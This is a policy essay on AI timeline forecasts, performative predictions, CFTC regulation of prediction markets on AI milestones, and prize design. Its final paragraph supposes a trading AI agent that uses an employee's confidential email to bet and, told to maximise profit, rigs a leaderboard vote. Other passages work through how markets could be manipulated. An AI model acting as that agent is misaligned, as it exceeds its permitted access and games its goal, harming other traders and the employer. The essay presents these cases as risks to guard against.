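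Microsoft had one reason to want OpenAI to declare AGI, which was that a declaration would lift the limit on how much computing power Microsoft could use to build its own AGI with OpenAI's technology. The limit was far above the size of the systems used to train leading models at the time, so this incentive was weak compared with the revenue share.

The panel limited OpenAI's power to make a false claim, because a declaration alone would no longer end the payments. But under the published terms, the panel would act only after OpenAI made a declaration. If OpenAI preferred to stay quiet, perhaps to avoid new regulation, Microsoft had no way under those terms to start the process.

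The AGI clause now appears to have ended. OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April that its payments would continue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft's licence would still run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. The announcement doesn't mention AGI, but Willison inferred from it that the clause had ended, and the Financial Times and The Decoder (*OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*) both reported that it had. A person familiar with Microsoft's position told the Financial Times that the company now had its revenue share "without the fear of them triggering the AGI clause".

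OpenAI's new agreement in April 2026 also affects contracts on whether the company will announce AGI. Before then, an announcement could have been the first step towards saving billions of dollars. OpenAI now has to weigh only the ordinary effects of making the claim, such as publicity and attention from regulators. A fall in the price of such a contract that spring could therefore have reflected the new agreement rather than any news about OpenAI's technology.

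### Can a short timeline make itself come true?

A forecast is performative if publishing it changes the probability of the event it predicts. Some critics of short AI timelines worry that publishing them draws money and talent into the field, which makes AGI arrive sooner. The evidence for this argument varies from premise to premise.

This requires, first, that people with money or power read the forecasts and believe them. JD Vance, the American vice-president, said in May 2025 that he had read *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in which AI surpasses people within a few years. Companies also give investors their own forecasts. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi reads Anthropic's prospectus as a plan built on AI that improves itself, with a warning that the company will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. That is an interpretation of a long legal document,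 but it suggests that a short timeline can be part of the case for buying shares.

Believers then have to invest more than they otherwise would. This is harder to establish, because the same progress that shortens forecasts also attracts investors directly. Somebody who put money into Anthropic after its revenue had grown more than tenfold may not have needed a forecast of AGI. The research on bond yields shows that investors react to new models, but it can't isolate the effect of a published date. A business that expects much better AI in two years might even delay buying today's.

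The extra money must also speed up research. It can pay for chips and researchers, but in the short run it may only bid up their prices, because new chip factories and power stations take years to build. Some of it will also go into products that do little to bring AGI closer.

Even if all this holds, the forecast may still be wrong. Suppose AGI would arrive in 15 years if forecasters said 15. Each year that they take off the published forecast brings the actual date forward by k years. If they publish a forecast of F years, AGI arrives after

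15 − k(15 − F) years.

Here k is the number of years AGI moves forward for each year cut from the forecast. If k is 0.2, a five-year forecast moves AGI from 15 years away to 13, so the forecast is still wrong by eight years. It comes true only if k is 1. People who worry about acceleration need only show that k is above zero, which is a much weaker claim than that short timelines are self-fulfilling.

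A stronger effect is possible if belief spreads. If one government's crash programme persuades another to start its own, a modest forecast might have little effect while a dramatic one sets off a race. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, describe a bank run of this kind. A newspaper publishes the chance p that a bank's customers will rush to withdraw their money, and readers react to it. The actual chance is then

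f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

A forecast is a fixed point if the chance after publication equals the chance published. This formula has three fixed points, at 10%, 60% and 90%. A forecast of 70% would raise the actual chance to about 72%, and if the newspaper kept correcting its forecast, the figure would end up near 90%. If the forecast started at 50%, the same corrections would lower it towards 10%.

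No study appears to have measured k for AI timelines or shown that they have more than one fixed point. The usual precedent for a self-fulfilling forecast is Moore's law, Gordon Moore's 1965 forecast of how quickly manufacturers would fit more components on a chip. Manufacturers later coordinated their plans around it, so it may have helped make itself true, but demand for faster computers would have led them to keep improving chips anyway. It seems reasonable to believe that short AI timelines attract some extra effort, but the claim that they make themselves come true remains conjecture.

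### Forecasts that defeat themselves

A forecast can also make an event less likely by prompting people to prevent it. Suppose the chance that AI will reach some dangerous capability by 2030 is 60% if nobody worries about it, and that each percentage point in a published forecast prompts enough caution to lower that chance by half a point. A forecaster who publishes 60% reduces the chance to 30% and will probably look like an alarmist. A forecast of 40% would be accurate, because it would lower the chance by 20 points, to 40%. But if the capability would be catastrophic, the public would be better off with the inaccurate forecast of 60%, because it reduces the risk more.

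There is little evidence that predictions of short timelines have slowed AI development. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking laboratories to pause the training of the most powerful models for six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no leading laboratory announced a pause in response. A company that believes AGI is near may find it harder to slow down than to speed up, because slowing down alone could leave it behind its competitors. According to thezvi's reading of Anthropic's prospectus, the company would admit outside evaluators on its own but would slow down only if the rest of the industry did. Governments can solve this problem by restricting every company at once, so alarming forecasts might have a larger effect through legislation.

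Missed forecasts can slow research too, because disappointed funders leave. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took until 1997. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a report criticising the field for failing to deliver what its researchers had promised, and the British government cut its funding. One forecast about chess can't have had much to do with such cuts, but they show why a researcher who wants steady support might avoid promising too much.

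### Why rewarding accuracy may not be enough

Paying forecasters only for accuracy may not avoid these problems. Under the Brier score, a forecaster does best to report her true belief, provided that her report doesn't affect the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, for any scoring rule that normally rewards honesty, there are cases where the report does affect the outcome and the only accurate forecast has a worse expected score than an inaccurate one.

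A simple example shows how. Suppose that publishing a probability p for "AGI by 2035" makes the actual chance 0.36 + 0.4p. The only fixed point is 60%, since 0.36 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.6. A forecaster who publishes 60% has an expected Brier score of

0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.240.

If she publishes 80%, the actual chance rises to 68%, and her expected score is

0.68 × 0.2² + 0.32 × 0.8² = 0.232.

Lower scores are better, so she does best by publishing 80%, even though she believes the chance will be only 68%. Her forecast is less honest, but it makes the outcome easier to predict, which here improves her score slightly more than the dishonesty worsens it.

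The forecaster has an incentive to make the outcome more certain, which can mean making AGI less likely. If publishing a forecast of p made the chance of AGI 0.24 + 0.4p, a forecast of 40% would match the resulting chance, but she would get the best expected score by publishing 20%. In the bank example, forecasts of 10% and 90% are both accurate and have the same expected Brier score, 0.09, so a newspaper that cared only about its score would have no reason to prefer the forecast that saves the bank.

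Oesterheld and colleagues also ran simulations, in which errors of more than 5% to 10% were common. They found that if the forecaster's influence is limited, a sponsor can design a scoring rule that keeps the error as small as she likes for a question with two possible answers. No rule can guarantee this for a question with more than two. A sponsor who asks what year AGI will arrive therefore can't rely on a better scoring rule to keep the error small.

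The theory assumes that a forecaster knows how her forecast will change events, but hardly anyone knows this about AI timelines. The effect is also tiny when her influence is small. If each percentage point in her forecast moved the actual chance by 0.01 percentage points, and the fixed point were still 60%, she would do best to publish 60.1%. An ordinary Metaculus user therefore has almost nothing to gain by distorting her forecast in this way. The head of a large AI laboratory has more influence, but he also has shares to sell and researchers to recruit, which are much stronger reasons to publish a date other than his best estimate.

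## Rules for markets and prizes tied to AI milestones

An exchange must register with the CFTC, the American derivatives regulator, before it can let the American public bet on when AGI will arrive. Prize sponsors have much more freedom and mostly set their own conditions.

### What the CFTC may forbid

A registered exchange may list only contracts that are not easy to manipulate. Congress has also given the CFTC the power, known as the Special Rule, to bar exchanges from listing certain types of contracts if it finds them contrary to the public interest. The rule covers contracts on war, terrorism, assassination, illegal activity, gaming and anything similar, according to the law firm Milbank's note *CFTC Proposes a Comprehensive Framework for Prediction Markets* (2026).

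The CFTC's own Rule 40.11, adopted in 2011, is stricter. Another law firm, Cahill (2026), describes it as a flat ban on five kinds of contract, without the public-interest analysis that the statute appears to require. The CFTC approved a replacement on 4 December 2026. Hindustan Times' *US backs prediction markets with new rules on betting* reports that the new rule takes effect 60 days after publication in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The 2011 rule will therefore apply until at least February 2027.

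*The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook* (Gayed, 2026) describes the new two-step review. The Commission first checks whether the contract involves a listed activity, which it does only if an event in that activity determines the payout. If so, the Commission decides whether the contract is contrary to the public interest.

The CFTC's June proposal, *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), says the Commission would consider whether the prices could inform economic decisions, whether the resolution criterion is clear and publicly verifiable, whether insiders would be tempted to misuse secrets, and whether the exchange could police the trading. If a ban would merely send traders to foreign exchanges, that would count against the ban.

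No CFTC rule appears to single out AI contracts. The table applies the June definitions to invented examples, which the Commission has not classified. The Commission defined gaming as an activity that people typically take part in for recreation or to entertain others, with rules and a measurable outcome that depends on luck, skill or athletic ability. Awards that judges decide, such as the Nobel Prize, don't count as gaming.

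| Contract | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| A Google model will lead Arena's leaderboard | Outside the list, since companies don't compete there for recreation |
| OpenAI will announce AGI | Outside the list |
| A robot will win a professional table-tennis tournament | Probably gaming, so open to review |
| An AI agent will break into a named hospital's computers | Very likely blocked, as a specific crime |
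| An AI accident will kill 1,000 people | Unclear, unless the deaths result from a crime or a war |

In June the CFTC said it would probably block contracts on a referee's decision or a single baseball pitch, partly because one person can determine the result. A few executives can likewise determine whether OpenAI announces AGI, but the Special Rule doesn't apply because an announcement isn't a game. To block a contract on that announcement, the CFTC would have to rely on the general requirement that contracts not be easy to manipulate.

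### How the anti-fraud rule applies to AI secrets

The CFTC's Rule 180.1 prohibits fraudulent schemes in connection with futures or swaps, a broad class of derivatives in which the CFTC includes most event contracts. The CFTC says the prohibition covers misusing confidential information in breach of an existing duty of trust to its source. An engineer who bets on her employer's secret launch date would fit that description, as would a contractor who bets on benchmark scores after promising the benchmark's owner to keep them private. A stranger who bets on what he overheard two engineers say on a train probably would not, because he has no duty of trust to their employer.

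A laboratory that bets on its own launch is using its own information, so it isn't misappropriating anyone else's. Derivatives law has long allowed businesses to trade on their own plans. A grain company, for example, can hedge its harvest without first announcing its size. A laboratory might therefore be able to buy such contracts lawfully if it didn't mislead other traders or manipulate the outcome. An exchange that wanted to prevent this would need its own rule prohibiting it.

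Since 2010, federal law has also prohibited federal employees, including scientists who test unreleased models, from using non-public information from their jobs to trade derivatives.

Investigators should soon find it easier to identify traders. A new CFTC rule, which applies from 29 January 2027, will make exchanges collect data on who is trading (Tupikova, *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*, 2026). Some of its requirements start in July 2027 or later (Foley & Lardner, *CFTC Finalizes Event-Contract Data Reporting Rule*, 2026). An investigator could then compare traders' names with a laboratory's staff list, but only for exchanges that report to the CFTC.

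### Bills in Congress, the states and other countries

On 19 November 2026 the Senate passed the DEATH BETS Act, which would bar contracts tied to terrorism, assassination, war, American military operations or an individual's death. It is the first bill on prediction markets to pass either chamber, according to Grigera Naón (2026), in *Senate passes first-ever prediction market bill as Democrats turn up heat*. The House has to pass it before the session ends on 3 January.

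The CFTC can already block most of these contracts, but a later Commission couldn't undo a ban written into statute, according to This Week in Gambling's *US Senate Passes DEATH BETS Act*. That matters because the Commission can change its position quickly. In 2024 it proposed to ban every contract in the listed categories, and in February 2026 it withdrew the proposal (CFTC, 2026). Its chairman, Michael Selig, cast the only recorded vote on the June replacement.

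Other bills would affect AI contracts marginally. *New bill would ban lawmakers, their families from betting on prediction markets* (Revell, 2026) describes the Stop Lawmakers From Predicting Act, which would forbid members of Congress to bet on policy, presumably including whether an AI law will pass. *Senate Passes Bill To Ban Death-Linked Prediction Markets* (Jarvis, 2026) reports that a House bill would create a whistleblower programme for prediction markets at the Justice Department. Staff at an AI laboratory could use it to report a colleague's bets.

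Many states regard the exchanges as unlicensed bookmakers. More than a dozen have taken action against Kalshi, and the CFTC and the Justice Department have sued several states in return (The Block, *Senate passes 'Death Bets Act' to ban prediction market contracts*, 2026). The CFTC argues that event contracts are swaps, which by statute can include contracts that depend on events with a potential "financial, economic, or commercial consequence". In October it proposed to write event contracts into the definition (Tupikova, *CFTC Carves Licensed Sportsbooks Out of the Swap Definition*, 2026).

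Federal appeals courts have taken different approaches to state regulation. In a case between Kalshi and New Jersey, the Third Circuit wrote that Congress had meant to replace a patchwork of state regulation. The Ninth Circuit held that Nevada could regulate sports betting, according to The Block's *CFTC moves to cement sports betting oversight with public interest rule* (2026), and the Supreme Court may have to settle the matter. The dispute is about sports. There is a stronger argument for treating a contract on the top AI model as a swap than one on a football game, because ranking first can affect a company's sales. But a state that defines gambling as any wager on an uncertain event could try to restrict both.

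In Britain, the Gambling Commission licenses betting exchanges, and cheating at gambling is a crime with a maximum sentence of two years. In 2025 the Commission charged 15 people with cheating over bets on the date of the 2024 general election. Prosecutors might treat a bet on a confidential AI launch date the same way. In 2024 France's gambling regulator pressed Polymarket to stop taking bets from French users, and Singapore blocked the site in early 2025.

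### The Policy Analysis Market and betting on harm

The best-known dispute over the morality of some event contracts took place in 2003. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was funding a Policy Analysis Market, where traders would bet on political, economic and military conditions in eight Middle Eastern countries. Robin Hanson helped design it. A sample screen on the project's website mentioned the assassination of Yasser Arafat, the Palestinian leader, and the overthrow of the king of Jordan. On 28 July two Democratic senators, Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan, attacked the project as a betting parlour for terrorism. The Pentagon cancelled it the next day, before trading had opened.

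Critics feared that terrorists would bet on an attack and then carry it out. Terrorists could also trade to deceive the authorities. In an example from the CFTC's June proposal, people planning an attack buy No on it, which lowers the price of Yes and may draw attention elsewhere. Many people also think it wrong to profit from a killing, even if the bet does nothing to cause it.

Defenders answered that the intelligence agencies had failed to foresee the attacks of September 2001 and needed better forecasts. They argued that a terrorist could make far more money by betting against airline shares than by trading in a small market. The income of life insurers and arms makers also depends on how many people die, and few people want to ban those businesses.

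The comparison with life insurance is weaker than it looks. Since 1774 British law has required anyone who insures a life to have an interest in that person's survival, because gamblers had been taking out policies on strangers. A widow who collects on her husband's policy has suffered a loss that a stranger betting on his death would not have.

The CFTC also doubts that prices would match the real risk of a terrorist attack, because the people who know most about a plot are those planning it and the officials trying to stop it, and the officials may not trade. It adds that anyone else who learns of a plot should tell the authorities instead of betting on it.

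### A contract on an AI catastrophe

Suppose a contract pays $1 if an AI system causes at least 1,000 deaths in a single event before 2031. The argument that a market would provide useful information is stronger here than for terrorism, because accidents aren't planned and many researchers outside the laboratories know something about how often AI systems disobey instructions or how carefully companies test them. If the price rose from 2 cents to 10, a government might have good reason to prepare.

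If a contract that pays $1 after a disaster trades at 2 cents, someone who found enough sellers could buy a million contracts for $20,000 and collect $1 million after a disaster. Very few people could cause one, and most of them would never consider it, but the contract would offer a large reward to the rare exception.

A contract on an event that kills 1,000 people would attract both criminals and honest forecasters, but a contract on human extinction would attract neither, because nobody could spend the winnings.

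An exchange could reduce the temptation to cause an incident by basing contracts on totals, such as the number of serious AI incidents that companies report in a year. The CFTC makes a similar distinction between a contract on one crime, which it would very likely block, and a contract on the crime rate over a wide area and a long period. Using totals works only if incidents are common enough that one more is unlikely to change the result.

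For the catastrophe itself, a Metaculus forecast seems better than a real-money market. It offers less reward for careful research, but it doesn't pay anyone if people die. Congress may end up prohibiting real-money contracts on the catastrophe anyway, since a court could read the DEATH BETS Act's ban on contracts tied to an individual's death as covering 1,000 deaths from an AI accident.

### Safeguards for ordinary AI contracts

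Most AI contracts concern launches and rankings, where the risks are insider trading and tampering. An exchange could ban a lab's employees from trading on their own company's milestones, and ban a benchmark's creators and graders from trading on its results. A contract on which AI company is on top needs a wider ban, because employees at every leading lab know something relevant to the outcome. Academics without access to confidential information should remain free to trade, so that prices reflect what they know. Under the June proposal, if a contract came up for review, the CFTC would count a ban on trading by likely insiders in its favour.

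Staff can evade a ban by asking a friend to trade for them, so an exchange might also limit how many contracts each trader may hold. If tampering costs c and Yes trades at p, a trader who could make Yes certain would gain at most 1 − p per contract. Tampering is then unprofitable if the limit is below

c / (1 − p).

If a leaderboard contract that pays $1 trades at 10 cents and rigging the votes would cost $5,000, a limit of about 5,550 contracts per trader would make rigging unprofitable. The limit would fall to 1,110 if the exchange feared that five friends might share the cost. But an honest trader who put the chance at 20% could expect to make only $555 under the higher limit, or $111 under the lower one, which wouldn't pay for much research. No useful limit would deter a benchmark's author who can tamper at almost no cost, so authors should be banned from trading.

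Delaying settlement protects against false data that someone catches quickly, as Spotify did with the streams of "Earrings". With interest at 4% a year, a week's wait costs the winner less than a tenth of a cent per dollar. The exchange would also have to change its rules to count corrections made during the week, which Kalshi's Arena terms don't currently allow. After the week, the result should be final, or losing traders would press the source for corrections indefinitely.

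An exchange could also ask the owner of the settlement source for consent before listing a contract. A leaderboard's owner could then watch for unusual voting before the deadline and stop its own staff from betting. The CFTC encourages exchanges to consult sports leagues before listing contracts on their games, and to share reports of suspicious trading with them. But a full veto would go too far, because a benchmark's owner could use it to prevent any market on an embarrassing result. If the exchange paid for consent with a share of its fees, the owner would also profit from a close and heavily traded contest.

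Funding disclosures can reveal interests that traders wouldn't otherwise see, such as OpenAI's in FrontierMath. A contract's terms could state who paid for the benchmark, who has seen the answers, and whether the exchange has a commercial agreement with any company in the contest. Disclosure doesn't prevent tampering, but it takes little effort and helps traders see whose results to check.

### Conditions on prizes

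American federal agencies that run prizes have to follow the America COMPETES Reauthorization Act of 2010. They must announce the rules, the prize amount and the basis for choosing a winner, and they can't appoint judges who work for an entrant or have a financial interest in one. The Act isn't specific to AI, and private sponsors don't have to follow it, but they could adopt the same conditions.

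The sponsor of an AI prize may have a product to sell, so it helps if someone else sets the threshold. A committee with no stake in the contest could publish a draft test, pay people to find ways of passing it without the ability it is supposed to measure, and correct the test before anyone spends money on an entry.

Safety conditions matter most when the prize rewards an ability that people could misuse. A sponsor could run all entries on isolated computers and test each one for dangerous abilities before scoring it. The sponsor should pay for these tests, because a $30,000 cost would drive out a small team that expected to win $20,000 on average but would hardly affect a large company. These conditions don't bind companies that never enter, so they address the acceleration argument only for work the prize itself causes.

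The ARC Prize and the AIMO Prize require winners to publish their methods. This suits puzzles, but a winning method for finding faults in software would help attackers as much as defenders. Security researchers commonly tell a program's maker about a fault and publish it about 90 days later. A sponsor could copy this by having winners give their code to the judges, who would warn the affected companies before releasing it.

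A sponsor may also want to cancel a prize that turns out to reward something dangerous, and that possibility makes the prize worth less to contestants. A one-in-five chance of winning $5 million is worth $1 million on average, but only $750,000 if the team thinks there is a one-in-four chance that the sponsor will cancel. The rules could reduce this doubt by stating the grounds for cancellation in advance and leaving the decision to an outside panel. They could also require a sponsor that cancels to give the prize money to safety research, so that it can't use danger as an excuse to keep the money.

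### Forecasts that trigger rules

A legislature could require laboratories to have a licence once traders put the chance of a dangerous capability within two years above 50%. A laboratory could promise to strengthen its security at the same threshold. Market prices could give early warning, whereas a rule that waits for the capability may come too late. No AI law in force appears to use a market price in this way, and laboratories' published commitments mostly depend on tests of their own models.

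A trigger can make an accurate price impossible. Suppose licences come into force if the price is above 50 cents, and the chance of the capability is 60% without licences and 30% with them. If the price is above 50 cents, the contract is worth only 30 cents, so traders sell. If the price falls below 50 cents, the contract is worth 60 cents, so they buy. The legislature could instead use a contract whose trades the exchange cancels if licensing begins, but its price would have the selection problem that affects decision markets.

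A trigger also makes manipulation much more rewarding. Suppose licences would not affect the date, everyone agrees that Yes is worth 55 cents, and a laboratory would lose $100 million if it needed a licence. To hold Yes at 49 cents until the deadline, it buys 2 million No contracts at 51 cents each. They are worth 45 cents, so it expects to lose

2,000,000 × $0.06 = $120,000,

and it avoids a cost more than 800 times as large. A campaigner for regulation might push the price up for the opposite reason. The laboratory could also leave the market alone and postpone publishing an impressive test result.

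Averaging the price over several months would make manipulation more expensive, because the manipulator would have to keep buying. Adding a Metaculus forecast would reduce the influence of rich traders, but anyone who could open many accounts might try to distort that forecast instead. Attaching smaller consequences to the number would be better protection. If a price above 50 cents only obliged a regulator to run its own tests early, a false alarm would do little harm and nobody would gain $100 million by preventing an alarm.

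### AI companies as partners of exchanges

According to press reports in July 2026, OpenAI shows its users Kalshi's odds only for sports. This restriction avoids the worst conflict of interest, because OpenAI doesn't control sports results. If it displayed odds on its own next launch, it would be advertising a bet whose outcome it controlled. It could also choose which AI contracts to show, and prominently displaying odds on its own model might attract customers as well as traders. If Kalshi paid it a share of trading fees, OpenAI would also gain from keeping a launch date uncertain.

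In December 2026 the CFTC proposed marketing rules that may apply to such arrangements. Exchanges would have to prevent promoters from hiding their ties to the platform, according to The Block's *CFTC targets influencer marketing, gambling-like trading in proposed prediction market rules* (2026), and oversee outside marketers, according to Coin Insider's *CFTC Proposes New Marketing and Trading Incentive Rules*. It is unclear whether a chatbot that displays odds would count as a marketer. Before that is settled, an AI company could refuse to show contracts on itself and its rivals, and could state beside every price whether the exchange pays for the space.

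AI agents that trade on a user's behalf can make position limits ineffective. If an exchange limits each trader to 5,000 contracts but treats every agent as a separate trader, one person running 1,000 agents could hold 5 million. Futures regulators already add up positions in accounts under common control when they apply such limits. Exchanges could do the same for agents, but they would need to know who owns each one.

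Responsibility is harder to assign when an AI agent places the trade. Suppose an employee gives an agent access to her work email and tells it to make money on Kalshi. It finds a launch date in a message and buys Yes. She never asked it to use a secret, but Rule 180.1 covers reckless conduct as well as deliberate fraud, and a court might well find it reckless to give a trading agent access to confidential mail. An agent told to maximise profit might also find that voting on a leaderboard is easier than forecasting it. Its owner could reduce both risks by keeping the agent away from her employer's data and from any website used to settle its bets.
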